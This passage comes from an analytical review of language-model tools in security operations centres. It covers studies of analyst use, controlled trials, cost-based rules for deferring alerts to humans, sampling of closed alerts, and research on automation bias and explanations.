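In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) found a similar division of work with a much simpler tool. They studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over 10 months in 2023 and 2024. The model could not search the internet or the SOC's systems, so analysts had to paste in whatever they wanted it to read.

Analysts asked about computer commands in about 31% of the queries, often with questions like "what does this do?", and asked the model to write or improve text in 22%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts wanted evidence and context so that they could decide for themselves. They recommend that tools present evidence by default and leave out labels such as "malicious".

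The 4% figure is weaker support for that advice than it looks. GPT-4 could not look up the machine, its owner or related alerts, and the company barred analysts from giving it confidential information. Analysts may have avoided asking for verdicts because the model had too little information. When they asked what a command did, GPT-4's answers often included the command's likely purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour, so analysts could receive something close to a verdict without asking for one.

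Use was also uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. One analyst stopped after two wrong answers in a row. The researchers had no data on speed or accuracy, so they could not say whether the model improved decisions. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped fund the work. CSIRO plans a follow-up study using two years of data.

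*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the introduction of language-model tools at a multinational company. Two doctoral students spent six months with its security staff, and 18 people took part. One tool wrote search queries for the company's SIEM. Analysts disliked its first version, which relied mostly on examples from the vendor's website and filled in some fields with generic or invented values.

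The researchers then added a separate box for an alert's logs, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute examples from their own work. Analysts reported using the tool more after these changes, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the better tool and how much from the director's support.

Another tool, meant to find machines that had stopped reporting to the security platform, never got direct access to internal systems because the company's AI governance team had not approved a language model that could call them on its own. Analysts had to supply the data by hand. The governance team therefore limited the evidence the tool could use, even though it never read the alerts itself.

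Hahn and colleagues' study and the university study share two authors and a method, so they support each other less than independent studies would. Both also measured adoption more closely than accuracy. Earlier research is thin too. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which is based on interviews with 25 practitioners, compares six previous studies of staff and AI tools in SOCs. Only two of the six concerned generative AI, and each covered a single organisation.

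### Controlled trials

Controlled trials can better estimate whether assistance improves people's work, because researchers choose the tasks and decide who gets help. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) studied incident summaries in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, using 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. According to Hahn and colleagues, summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. When analysts worked with the model, the summaries were more readable and consistent and took less effort. This supports having analysts and models write summaries together, but a good summary can still describe a wrong verdict.

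*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) tested people on detecting phishing emails and intrusions. Each participant worked alone first and then with a language model, so practice could account for some of any improvement.

Microsoft sponsored two randomised trials of its own products. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found that people using Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant were 34.53% more accurate and took 29.79% less time. The participants were IT administrators, and their tasks included finding out why a user could not sign in. Deciding whether a successful sign-in came from an attacker is a different problem, because an attacker tries to look like the user.

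The other trial is closer to alert triage. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that examines emails reported as possible phishing. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. If accuracy means the share of correct verdicts and 77% is a relative gain, the control group was right at most about 56% of the time, which left more room for improvement than a more accurate group would have.

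The agent also sorted the queue, and Bono found that this contributed significantly to the gain in efficiency. Sorting helps a SOC with a long queue because an analyst who sees the malicious emails first will find more of them per minute, even without judging any single email better.

Bono also reports that analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not tend to accept its malicious verdicts without scrutiny. This is reassuring about false alarms but less informative about missed attacks, which depend on how carefully analysts check the emails that the agent labels benign. If analysts spend more of their time on the emails it labels malicious, they may have less time for the ones it labels benign.

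## How can a rule decide which alerts go to a person?

An analyst filed each of the university's 108 tickets, regardless of how much of the investigation the agent had done. A SOC that wants its analysts to see fewer alerts has to let software finish some cases alone. Deferral means that the software passes the remaining cases to a person under a stated rule.

### Which part of the work to automate

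*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four functions that a designer can automate separately, each to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. An older scale by Sheridan and Verplank has ten levels. At the lowest, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the next level up, the computer gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At the highest, it acts without consulting anyone.

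Neither the university's agent nor the out-of-office script has a single level of automation. The agent was highly automated in gathering information but could not act, while the script gathers very little information and acts without human approval. The four functions do not include accountability for the outcome.

The framework is more useful for describing a design than for predicting how well it will work. Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people controlling complex industrial processes, and write that human factors models showed "little utility in predicting performance outcomes".

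### Three modes, and two positions for the analyst

Ndichu and colleagues sort the 87 studies in their survey into three modes. In automation, the system screens alerts by itself. In augmentation, it supplies information and leaves the decision to an analyst. In collaboration, analysts and the system adapt to each other, for example when the system learns from analysts' corrections which alerts to pass on.

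Fewer studies examine systems that share decisions with analysts than systems that replace or inform them. One count lists 55 studies of automation, 25 of augmentation and seven of collaboration. No second person independently checked this classification, and the seven include Singh and colleagues' study of analysts asking GPT-4 questions, which looks more like augmentation.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) is an example of augmentation. The tool learns from analysts which background facts to show for an alert. In a test with 13 non-experts, it raised the accuracy of their verdicts by 21.1% and cut their time by 24%, but a person still decided every case.

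A system has a "human in the loop" if its actions wait for someone's approval, and a "human on the loop" if it acts on its own while someone watches and can stop or reverse the action. Watching works fairly well when the system isolates machines, because the owner of a laptop isolated by mistake will soon complain. But nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, so an analyst who is nominally on the loop may never look at it. A deferral rule puts analysts in the loop for the alerts it sends them and, at most, on the loop for the others.

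### What each choice costs

A rule can compare the average losses from closing the alert, isolating the machine and asking a person. Suppose the loss, in some common unit, is 1,000 for a missed intrusion, 20 for isolating a harmless machine and 2 for a review. Assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes and that isolating a machine stops an attack completely.

If *p* is the probability that the alert comes from an attack, then on average closing the alert costs 1,000*p* and isolating the machine costs 20(1 − *p*). A review costs 2 regardless of *p*.

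| Probability of an attack | Close | Isolate | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 19.98 | 2 |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 2 |
| 95% | 950 | 1 | 2 |

Closing an alert costs less than reviewing it when 1,000*p* is less than 2, that is, when *p* is below 0.002. Isolating costs less than a review when 20(1 − *p*) is less than 2, that is, when *p* is above 0.90. Between those limits, the system should defer to an analyst. In general, the lower limit is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed intrusion, and the upper limit is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a wrongful isolation.

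The limits depend on the machine as well as the alert. If wrongly isolating a critical server costs 5,000, the upper limit rises to 0.9996 and the lower limit stays at 0.002. A score of 0.95 would be high enough to isolate an office laptop automatically, but not the server.

Without an analyst, the system would have to either close the alert or isolate the machine. For the laptop, isolating would have the lower expected cost at any probability above 20/1,020, or about 2%, so most of the machines it isolated could be harmless. Analysts are valuable here because a review costs much less than either mistake. If a review cost more than about 19.6, deferring to an analyst would never be worthwhile.

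A review also gives an attacker time to act. If the delay adds 100 to the cost whenever the attack is real, a review costs 2 + 100*p*, and the upper limit for the laptop falls from 0.90 to 0.15. It would then make sense to isolate many doubtful machines immediately and have an analyst release the harmless ones.

Few organisations could put a reliable price on a missed intrusion. Ndichu and colleagues describe the possible damage as unbounded, which, if taken literally, would push the lower limit to zero and stop the system from closing any alerts. They report that designers usually cap the share of malicious alerts the system may miss, typically below 2%, and suppress as many alerts as that cap allows. This avoids having to price a breach, but it treats a missed attack on the payroll server the same as one on a guest's phone.

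### Bad scores and fallible reviewers

The rule treats the system's score as a probability, so it fails if the score is poorly calibrated. Suppose the system gives 10,000 alerts a score of 0.001 and closes them all. If the score is right, they include 10 attacks, and missing them costs 10,000. If 1% are actually attacks, closing the alerts costs 100,000, while reviewing every one would have cost 20,000.

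Extreme limits, like very low false-positive rates, take many cases to verify. After *n* cases without an error, an organisation can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that no more than four in 10,000 alerts above the critical server's limit are false, it would need about 7,500 such alerts in a row, all of them real. Hardly any organisation will ever have that many, so in practice a limit of 0.9996 leaves the decision to a person.

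Reviewers make mistakes too, as the tests of working analysts showed. Suppose that a reviewer recognises 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless alerts, and that the SOC isolates a machine whenever the reviewer confirms the alert. The average cost of a review then becomes

2 + 1,000 × 0.10*p* + 20 × 0.05(1 − *p*) = 3 + 99*p*.

For the laptop, accounting for reviewer errors shrinks the range of attack probabilities that call for human review from 0.002–0.90 to about 0.003–0.14. At a probability of 0.5, the expected loss is 10 for isolating the machine and 52.5 for a review, because the reviewer dismisses one real attack in ten. A SOC that assumed its reviewers were perfect would send them many alerts that it could handle better without them.

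### Learning to defer

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is equally good at every kind of alert, which is unrealistic. An analyst who can call the accountant may resolve a travel alert almost every time but struggle with a disguised script.

A simple deferral rule passes on any case in which the system's confidence is low. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, contrast this with learning to defer, which also estimates whether the person would do better. If *h* is the system's answer, *m* the person's answer and *y* the truth, the system keeps a case with features *x* when

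P(*h* = *y* | *x*) > P(*m* = *y* | *x*),

and otherwise defers.

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of being right about each of two alerts, one for travel and one for a script. Analysts are right about 95% of such travel alerts and 70% of such script alerts. A rule that defers every alert below 85% confidence would send both to an analyst, but a learning-to-defer rule would send only the travel alert.

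This basic version counts all mistakes equally, so it shares the weakness of overall accuracy. If 1% of a type of alert comes from attacks, a system that closes them all is right 99% of the time, so it will keep every case from an analyst who is right 95% of the time. With the costs above, closing such an alert costs 10 on average, while having the analyst review it costs about 4. Alves and colleagues therefore weight each mistake by its cost.

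To learn where people do better, the system needs past cases with both a person's answer and the correct one. Many earlier methods needed every expert's answer to every training case, but a SOC normally has only one analyst's verdict per alert. Alves and colleagues train a separate model that predicts whether a given analyst would be right and needs only one person's answer per training case.

They also warn against training the classifier and the deferral rule together. With joint training, the classifier can fail to learn the cases that will be passed on, so it does badly on them if the analysts are away, as could happen in a SOC on a holiday weekend. People's abilities also change as they gain experience, tire or leave. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) explains that the standard method assumes these abilities stay the same.

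### When there are too few analysts

A rule can send analysts more cases than they have time to review. *After the Breach* (2024) examined 11 systems for automating the analysis of attacks and found that only one took analysts' time into account.

When time is short, the SOC should review the alerts where a review saves the most, which may not be those with the highest scores. With a perfect reviewer and the original costs, reviewing a laptop alert at a probability of 50% saves 8, since isolating the machine without a review costs 10 on average. At 2%, where closing the alert and isolating the machine cost about the same, a review saves nearly 18. On the critical server, a review at 50% saves 498.

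When analysts are short of time, reviewing one alert leaves another unreviewed, so the rule should count each review as a larger loss. If analysts have time only for alerts where a review would save at least 10 net, the rule should count a review as a loss of 12 instead of 2. The system should then close laptop alerts with a probability below 0.012, isolate the laptop when the probability is above 0.40, and send the rest to analysts.

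Alves and colleagues assign a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the cost of wrong decisions, given how many cases each analyst can take. Without such limits, a rule could send everything to the best analyst. They tested the method on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, and it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. The simulated analysts' mistakes depended on the features of each case, which is more realistic than random errors, but real analysts may make different mistakes.

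### Results on security data

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, applied the idea to security alerts. Their system decides how urgent an alert is, not whether it is malicious:

1. A classifier assigns the alert a priority, such as critical, high or low.
2. The system looks for a matching alert that an analyst has already checked. If it finds one, the analyst's earlier priority replaces the classifier's.
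3. For a new alert, a second model either accepts the classifier's priority or defers to an analyst.
4. The analyst's answer goes back to the second model as feedback, so it can learn which deferrals were useful.

The system improved accuracy on critical alerts over the methods it was tested against, by 13–16% on one public collection of network traffic and by 60–67% on another. It also deferred 37% fewer alerts on the first collection.

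These results are encouraging for the method but weak evidence about a working SOC. Ndichu and colleagues point out that the analysts' feedback was simulated and that the measure of accuracy was nonstandard, which makes the gains hard to compare with other work. There is also a risk that an analyst will wrongly mark an alert as unimportant. The store of checked alerts would then apply that priority to every matching alert, overriding the classifier, and the system wouldn't send those alerts to an analyst again.

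In malware detection, *DRMD* (2025) lets a detector decline to classify a file (reject it) when information is lacking, uncertainty is high or the data has drifted. The study tried three penalties for rejection and compared methods at about the same number of rejections. Otherwise, a detector could look more accurate just by rejecting more of the hard files.

The largest test took place in a live SOC. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at Sophos, a security company that monitors other organisations' networks. The system predicts whether analysts would investigate a new alert, mainly from what they did with similar ones, such as alerts of the same type or about the same user. It can close alerts whose score for investigation falls below a threshold, and it ranks the rest for analysts.

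Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%. That is within the 2% budget, but the system may still have wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts. This estimate assumes that about 13% of the live alerts deserved investigation, the same share that analysts had put into investigations in the development data, and that the system closed 1.36% of those. The number of missed incidents would probably be lower, because each investigation in the development data covered about five alerts and an analyst might have seen one of the others.

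Two of the three researchers worked for Sophos, so the company was largely assessing its own system. The system also learns from analysts' actions, but analysts don't act on the alerts it closes. If it closes every alert of a certain type, its record of how analysts treat that type will slowly go out of date.

### A model in which review lowers detection

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, September 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a SOC misses more attacks when it sends every alert to a person. The model has three layers of detectors and raises an alert if any layer flags an event. Together, the layers flag 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of benign events.

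Analysts review a random share *q* of the alerts. They confirm 90% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. The system acts on every alert that nobody reviews. The shares of attacks and benign events that lead to action are therefore

detection = 0.984 × (0.90*q* + 1 − *q*)

false alarms = 0.143 × (0.05*q* + 1 − *q*).

With full review, *q* is 1, so detection is 0.984 × 0.90 = 0.885 and false alarms are 0.143 × 0.05 = 0.007. The results for partial review also follow from the equations, to within 0.001:

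| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Benign events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.143 |
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.126 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.109 |
| All | 0.885 | 0.007 |

Detection falls because analysts wrongly dismiss a tenth of the true alerts, all of which the system would have acted on without review. In the model, 2% of events are attacks, so 10,000 events include 200 attacks. Full review results in about 20 more missed attacks than no review, but about 1,330 fewer wrongful actions. At the laptop costs used earlier, full review is cheaper, with a total of about 27,500 compared with 31,200 for no review. If a missed intrusion cost 2,000 instead of 1,000, no review would be much cheaper.

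In Aljumaily and colleagues' equations, each additional review lowers detection by one constant amount and false alarms by another. With fixed costs, the total cost is therefore always lowest when analysts review either no alerts or all of them, so the equations do not support the paper's conclusion that the best amount of review lies in between. A middle amount can be best if the SOC chooses which alerts to review, as the cost rule does, or if the cost of each review rises with the workload.

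They also expect better results if analysts review the highest-priority alerts first instead of a random selection. In this model, the results would be worse because the highest-scoring alerts include more real attacks. Analysts would wrongly dismiss more attacks and filter out fewer false alarms for the same effort.

Both results depend on the system acting on every unreviewed alert. In many SOCs, unreviewed alerts wait in a queue without any action. Detection would then be 0.984 × 0.90*q*, or about 0.11 with 12% of alerts reviewed and 0.885 with all of them, so each extra review would raise detection. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that failures in automated response would strengthen the case for relying on people.

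The model contains no field data. It uses simulated detectors with independent errors and an assumed analyst accuracy that stays constant however many alerts the analysts read. It shows that full review can reduce detection under certain conditions, but not that it does so in any real SOC.

### Checking what nobody flagged

Even with perfect analysts, detection in this model would reach only 0.984, because about three of the 200 attacks raise no alert and reviewing flagged events cannot recover them. Some successful attacks at the supercomputing centre likewise raised no alert in its network tool. Analysts who review only the remaining queue also cannot catch attacks whose alerts were closed automatically by software.

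The remedy is to have people investigate a random sample of closed alerts and unflagged events. Suppose a system closes 60,000 alerts a month and analysts investigate a random 600 of them. If they find two real attacks, the best estimate is that the system closed 200 real attacks that month, although the true number could plausibly be from about 25 to 720. If they find none, there could still be as many as 300.

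To show that fewer than 0.2% of closed alerts are attacks, analysts would need to check a sample of about 1,500 and find none. At 2 per review, this would cost 3,000, as much as three missed intrusions. The 0.2% limit is an average across all closed alerts, so a SOC may also need separate samples for the types of alert it considers risky.

Reviewers' errors can badly distort the estimate. A reviewer who mistakes 5% of harmless alerts for attacks would report about 30 attacks in a sample of 600 that contained none. Someone else should therefore confirm each apparent attack before the SOC counts it.

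Unflagged events are much harder to sample because so few are attacks. At Axelsson's small site, analysts would have to read an average of 50,000 random records to find one from an attack, even if the detector had missed every attack. They can improve their chances by examining all the records from a machine or account, since an intrusion usually leaves several traces, and by sampling more heavily where attacks are more likely.

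Analysts can sample events at different rates and still get a fair estimate of missed attacks if every event has a known chance of selection. If they check one in 10 events just below the alert threshold and one in 10,000 of the others, each attack they find near the threshold represents about 10, and each one elsewhere represents about 10,000. A single attack found in the second group would change the estimate greatly, so a SOC would also want to test the detector with planted attacks.

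A 1% sample of closed alerts will include only about 1% of the attacks among them, and an analyst may reach those after the damage is done. Sampling is mainly useful for correcting the rule. If analysts find that the system is closing real attacks of a certain type, the SOC can lower the limit for that type before the system closes thousands more.

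## Does human review still work when the machine has judged first?

An analyst who rechecks a closed alert usually knows that software judged it benign, and knowing this can affect the check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to miss what the machine did not flag. In the review model of Aljumaily and colleagues, analysts recognise 90% of attacks whatever the machine has concluded, so the model does not account for this bias.

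Seeing the agent's verdict first could make analysts miss many more attacks. Suppose an agent wrongly closes 50 of every 1,000 attack alerts and analysts review every closure. If they recognise 90% of those attacks and the verdict does not sway them, they miss five. If the word "benign" leads equally skilled analysts to dismiss half of the attacks they would otherwise have recognised, they miss about 27.

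### Following wrong advice and overlooking silence

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors. In an error of commission, a person accepts a machine's wrong output without examining it critically. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If an agent wrongly labels the accountant's Singapore login as travel and the analyst agrees without checking, the analyst commits the first error. If a thief logs in through a London server and nobody looks at the mailbox because no alert fired, the SOC commits the second.

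The bias starts from a sensible habit of accepting the tool's answer, because checking takes effort and a good tool is usually right. The habit becomes dangerous when it replaces the search for evidence in cases where the tool is wrong.

Anchoring adds to the problem because people's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see, even when they know enough to judge for themselves. An analyst who first reads "benign, probably travel" may look for a hotel booking and stop after finding one. Without that initial verdict, the same analyst might also have checked whether the mailbox was forwarding messages to an outside address.

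### Why rare attacks make both errors worse

Suppose one in 1,000 alerts that an agent closes comes from an attack, and an analyst rechecks 50 closures a day. The analyst will encounter a wrong closure about once every 20 working days, and has a 78% chance of encountering none in a five-day week. At 10 minutes a check, the analyst spends about 167 hours on checks for each wrong closure encountered, and may still fail to recognise it.

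With experience, analysts therefore come to see checking as a waste of time, and they seldom see any harm from skipping a check. Searching through activity that no detector flagged is even less rewarding.

Experiments in other fields give this argument some indirect support. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving an agent may therefore make its reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain.

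A better agent does not necessarily make the SOC less safe. With no human review at all, an agent that wrongly closed five of every 1,000 attack alerts would miss five attacks, as many as the weaker agent and the unswayed analysts missed together. An engineer interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said that over-reliance would not matter if a model never made errors. But a SOC cannot assume that an agent's error rate will stay low, because attackers can switch to a technique that the agent misjudges. Its errors could then become common after its reviewers have stopped looking for them.

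### What practitioners fear

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, published in August 2026, reports interviews with 25 practitioners in 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and security chiefs. They rated five risks of using language models: invented information, bias, declining performance, leaks of sensitive data and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could let an attack through.

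The older complaint was about false alarms. One security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most interviewees thought a language model should err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people.

A SOC manager described how that check could disappear without anyone deciding to end it. People come to trust a language model by using it in daily life, then use it for security work, where it also does well. At some point they skip a review because skipping is easier, and then they skip another. Eventually the model is making more and more of the decisions and nobody has noticed. The SOC's written procedure could still require an analyst to review every verdict, so a manager who read only the procedure would think the safeguard was working.

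Interviewees also blamed inexperience, time pressure, exhaustion and explanations that sound coherent even when they are wrong. Some thought analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system. If so, having an analyst review the system's verdict keeps a person answerable for it but may also give that person less reason to check it.

Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, but many believe language models help junior staff most. If both are right, the people who benefit most from an agent may be the least able to review its work.

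These are all perceptions. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always verify a model's output, but the manager who described review lapsing was warning about what could happen, and nobody measured how often it does. The interviewers put over-reliance on the list themselves, which may have made it seem more important. The participants were volunteers who had used language models, and most were in Western Europe.

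Analysts at the university SOC accepted every benign verdict the agent gave. This is consistent with the same worry but does not confirm it, because those verdicts may all have been correct.

### Experiments in other jobs

Researchers could measure automation bias directly by giving analysts alerts whose true cause the researchers already know and attaching wrong advice to some of them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes a related experiment as future work, in which senior and junior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure with and without a language model. Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent comes fairly close, but its reassuring result concerned malicious verdicts, and automation bias is more dangerous when the machine wrongly gives a benign verdict.

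Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people, 25 of them pathologists (specialists who examine tissue for signs of disease), to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA test.

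In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, participants who had been right alone became wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI system. In 29, they went from wrong to right. The system still reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because participants' estimates can move closer to the truth on most images but cross the 25% line in the wrong direction on a few.

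The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI system was right, so when its estimate was wrong, people must have given in more than 7% of the time. But no group repeated the task without AI, and people's estimates vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

Participants gave the system's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one. With those weights, someone who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would tend to settle a little below 30%, across the decision threshold. A 10-second limit did not make participants switch from right to wrong more often, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. More experienced participants relied on the system less.

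Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. On the easier images, where they could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials with AI advice and the public in 9.0%. The denominators for these rates, like that for the 7% in pathology, include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate switching rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

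The cadets had more training and more knowledge of AI than the public, but the groups also differed in other ways, and the public took the test three years earlier. The comparison therefore cannot show that training caused the difference. The study also did not test errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only if they received a recommendation.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these trials, but that figure is hard to interpret. Only about half of the recommendations were correct, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include participants who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice.

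A survey of earlier research is more encouraging for SOCs. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) tried to explain why some studies found automation bias and others did not. Much of the evidence for the bias came from paid online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found weaker bias or none. An analyst triaging alerts from a familiar network is like those experts, but at the end of a night shift, with hundreds of similar tickets waiting, the analyst may put in no more effort than an online worker.

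The percentages from pathology and West Point do not carry over to a SOC, because the tasks differ and because wrong advice was common in both experiments. About half of the aircraft recommendations were wrong, and the pathology system made substantial errors on about half of the images, so participants had many chances to notice that the advice was unreliable. Reviewers of a SOC agent that is wrong once in 1,000 closures have very few such chances, so they might accept a wrong verdict more often than the pathologists or cadets did.

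### Do explanations help reviewers?

The most common proposal is for the system to explain its verdict. Before language models, analysts could not tell what a score meant. Oesch, Bridges and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of the Usability of Machine Learning Based Tools for the Security Operations Center*, studied six US Navy analysts using two machine learning tools. The analysts had no clear idea of how the tools produced their scores, which led them to mistrust and misuse the tools. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners, who saw value in explanations but said that existing methods did not fit their work.

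A language model removes part of this difficulty by explaining its verdict in ordinary prose. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* wanted reasons and sources so that they could check a model's assessment. Others doubted that these explanations would protect them. One analyst warned that the sources a model cites are not always reliable, and an engineer had seen models argue persuasively for wrong answers.

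An explanation helps a reviewer find errors only if explanations of wrong verdicts tend to look different from explanations of right ones. Suppose one closure in 1,000 is wrong, and an agent writes a convincing report for 95% of its correct closures and 90% of its wrong ones. About one in 1,060 of the closures with convincing reports is then wrong, so a convincing report provides almost no evidence that a closure is correct, although it may make the analyst feel much more certain. An unconvincing report is a little more useful, since it raises the chance of an error to about one in 500.

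Research in other fields is mixed. Ziadeh and Knoche describe studies in which people considered a recommendation longer when they also saw evidence against it, and others in which such evidence only added to their mental workload. Descriptions of a model's training data and known weaknesses reduced automation bias in some studies and had no effect in others. The pathologists also saw explanations, including markings of the cells the system had detected, and still changed right answers to wrong ones. Rosbach and colleagues did not test a version without explanations, so the markings may have prevented other errors.

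According to Ziadeh and Knoche, domain experts seem to rely less on explanations of individual recommendations because they can often decide from the raw data. They care more about how the model works in general. An experienced analyst may therefore find a note that an agent has no data on approved maintenance work more useful than another paragraph explaining its verdict.

### Confidence signals fitted to the cost of error

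Another remedy is to change how the system presents its confidence. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, argue that a probability is of little use to analysts unless the screen connects it to the consequences of being wrong. In their example, a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so escalating an alert is the better choice when the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or about 0.09.

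The study's proposed screen shows a calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation based on a threshold. The study compared three rules on a public network traffic dataset, using two standard classifiers. One rule, set at 0.7, represents analysts who trust only high scores.

| Classifier | Rule for escalating | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Score of at least 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 |
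| Logistic regression | Score of at least 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated score of at least 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest | Score of at least 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest | Score of at least 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Random forest | Calibrated score of at least 0.09 | 77 | 18,007 |

The proposed rule missed far fewer attacks than the 0.5 rule but increased false alarms by 57% for one classifier and 50% for the other. At the assumed costs, this is a good tradeoff. It would be less attractive if the extra alerts tired the analysts and made them check each one less carefully.

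The results contain no evidence about human analysts, because the simulation represents them with thresholds. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners but left it for future work. Their additional safety rule, which escalates uncertain alerts (those with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55), has no effect at these costs because alerts above 0.09 are already escalated. The test data contained at least 32,490 attacks, so it does not resemble a queue in which attacks are rare.

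The screen would not solve the problem of review even if analysts used it as intended. If they always followed the recommendation, the SOC could apply the threshold automatically and get the same result. Analysts add something only when they catch a case the system has scored wrongly. But when the screen clearly displays a 1% probability, they have less reason to look at an attack that should have scored 90%.

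The West Point experiment shows that such signals can change behaviour without carrying useful information. Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The researchers had chosen at random whether each recommendation was correct, so the description could not help the cadets decide which advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless interpret the difference as well-calibrated trust, and outside the experiment it would be sensible to trust a tested system more.

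### Judging before seeing the answer

Analysts can also reach their own verdict before seeing the agent's. In the research that Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed, people relied more on an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming a view. Those who formed a view first tended to use the advice more appropriately and decide more accurately. This remedy acts on anchoring more directly than the other three.

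Having analysts judge before they see the machine's verdict does not remove the bias. Participants in the aircraft experiment always gave an answer before they saw the advice, and some still abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. A SOC could keep both verdicts and send disagreements to a second analyst, so that nobody could replace a correct first judgement unnoticed.

The main objection to having analysts judge alerts before seeing the agent's report is the extra time it takes. Suppose a SOC handles 400 alerts a day, and an analyst needs 10 minutes to judge an alert without the report and five with it. Judging every alert without the report first would add about 33 hours of work a day, cancelling the time the agent saves. Doing this for a random 5% of alerts would add about 100 minutes a day.

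A 5% sample would not protect the other 95% of alerts. It would show the SOC how often analysts agree with the agent when they haven't seen its verdict, which can't be measured from ordinary review. But if one alert in 1,000 were an attack that the agent had wrongly closed, a sample of 20 alerts a day would include one only about every 50 working days, so the SOC would still need planted attacks to measure misses.

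In a faster version, analysts see the evidence the agent has collected, but its verdict stays hidden until they enter their own. This keeps most of the time the agent saves them on searching. It is a weaker check, though, because the agent chose what to search for, and an analyst who sees only its results may overlook the same things.

### Evidence that is cheap to check

Analysts are more likely to check a claim if checking takes seconds. This may partly explain why use of the university's agent rose after it began attaching screenshots. Ziadeh and Knoche note a similar advantage in tasks that involve images or text. If a system circles a possible tumour, for example, a doctor can look at that spot and decide.

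According to the same survey, the drawback is that people tire of looking through images or text and may then review only what the system has highlighted. Easy checks can therefore reduce errors of commission while making errors of omission more likely. For example, a doctor may correctly reject the circled spot and never examine the rest of the scan.

For a closed alert, the important evidence is often what the agent did not find. One agent in Tsegai and colleagues' tests missed a scan because it searched for only a single web address. A screenshot of that search would not have helped an analyst who did not notice how narrow it was. A report that an analyst can check quickly should therefore state which logs the agent searched, over what period and for which terms, and which relevant records it could not open.

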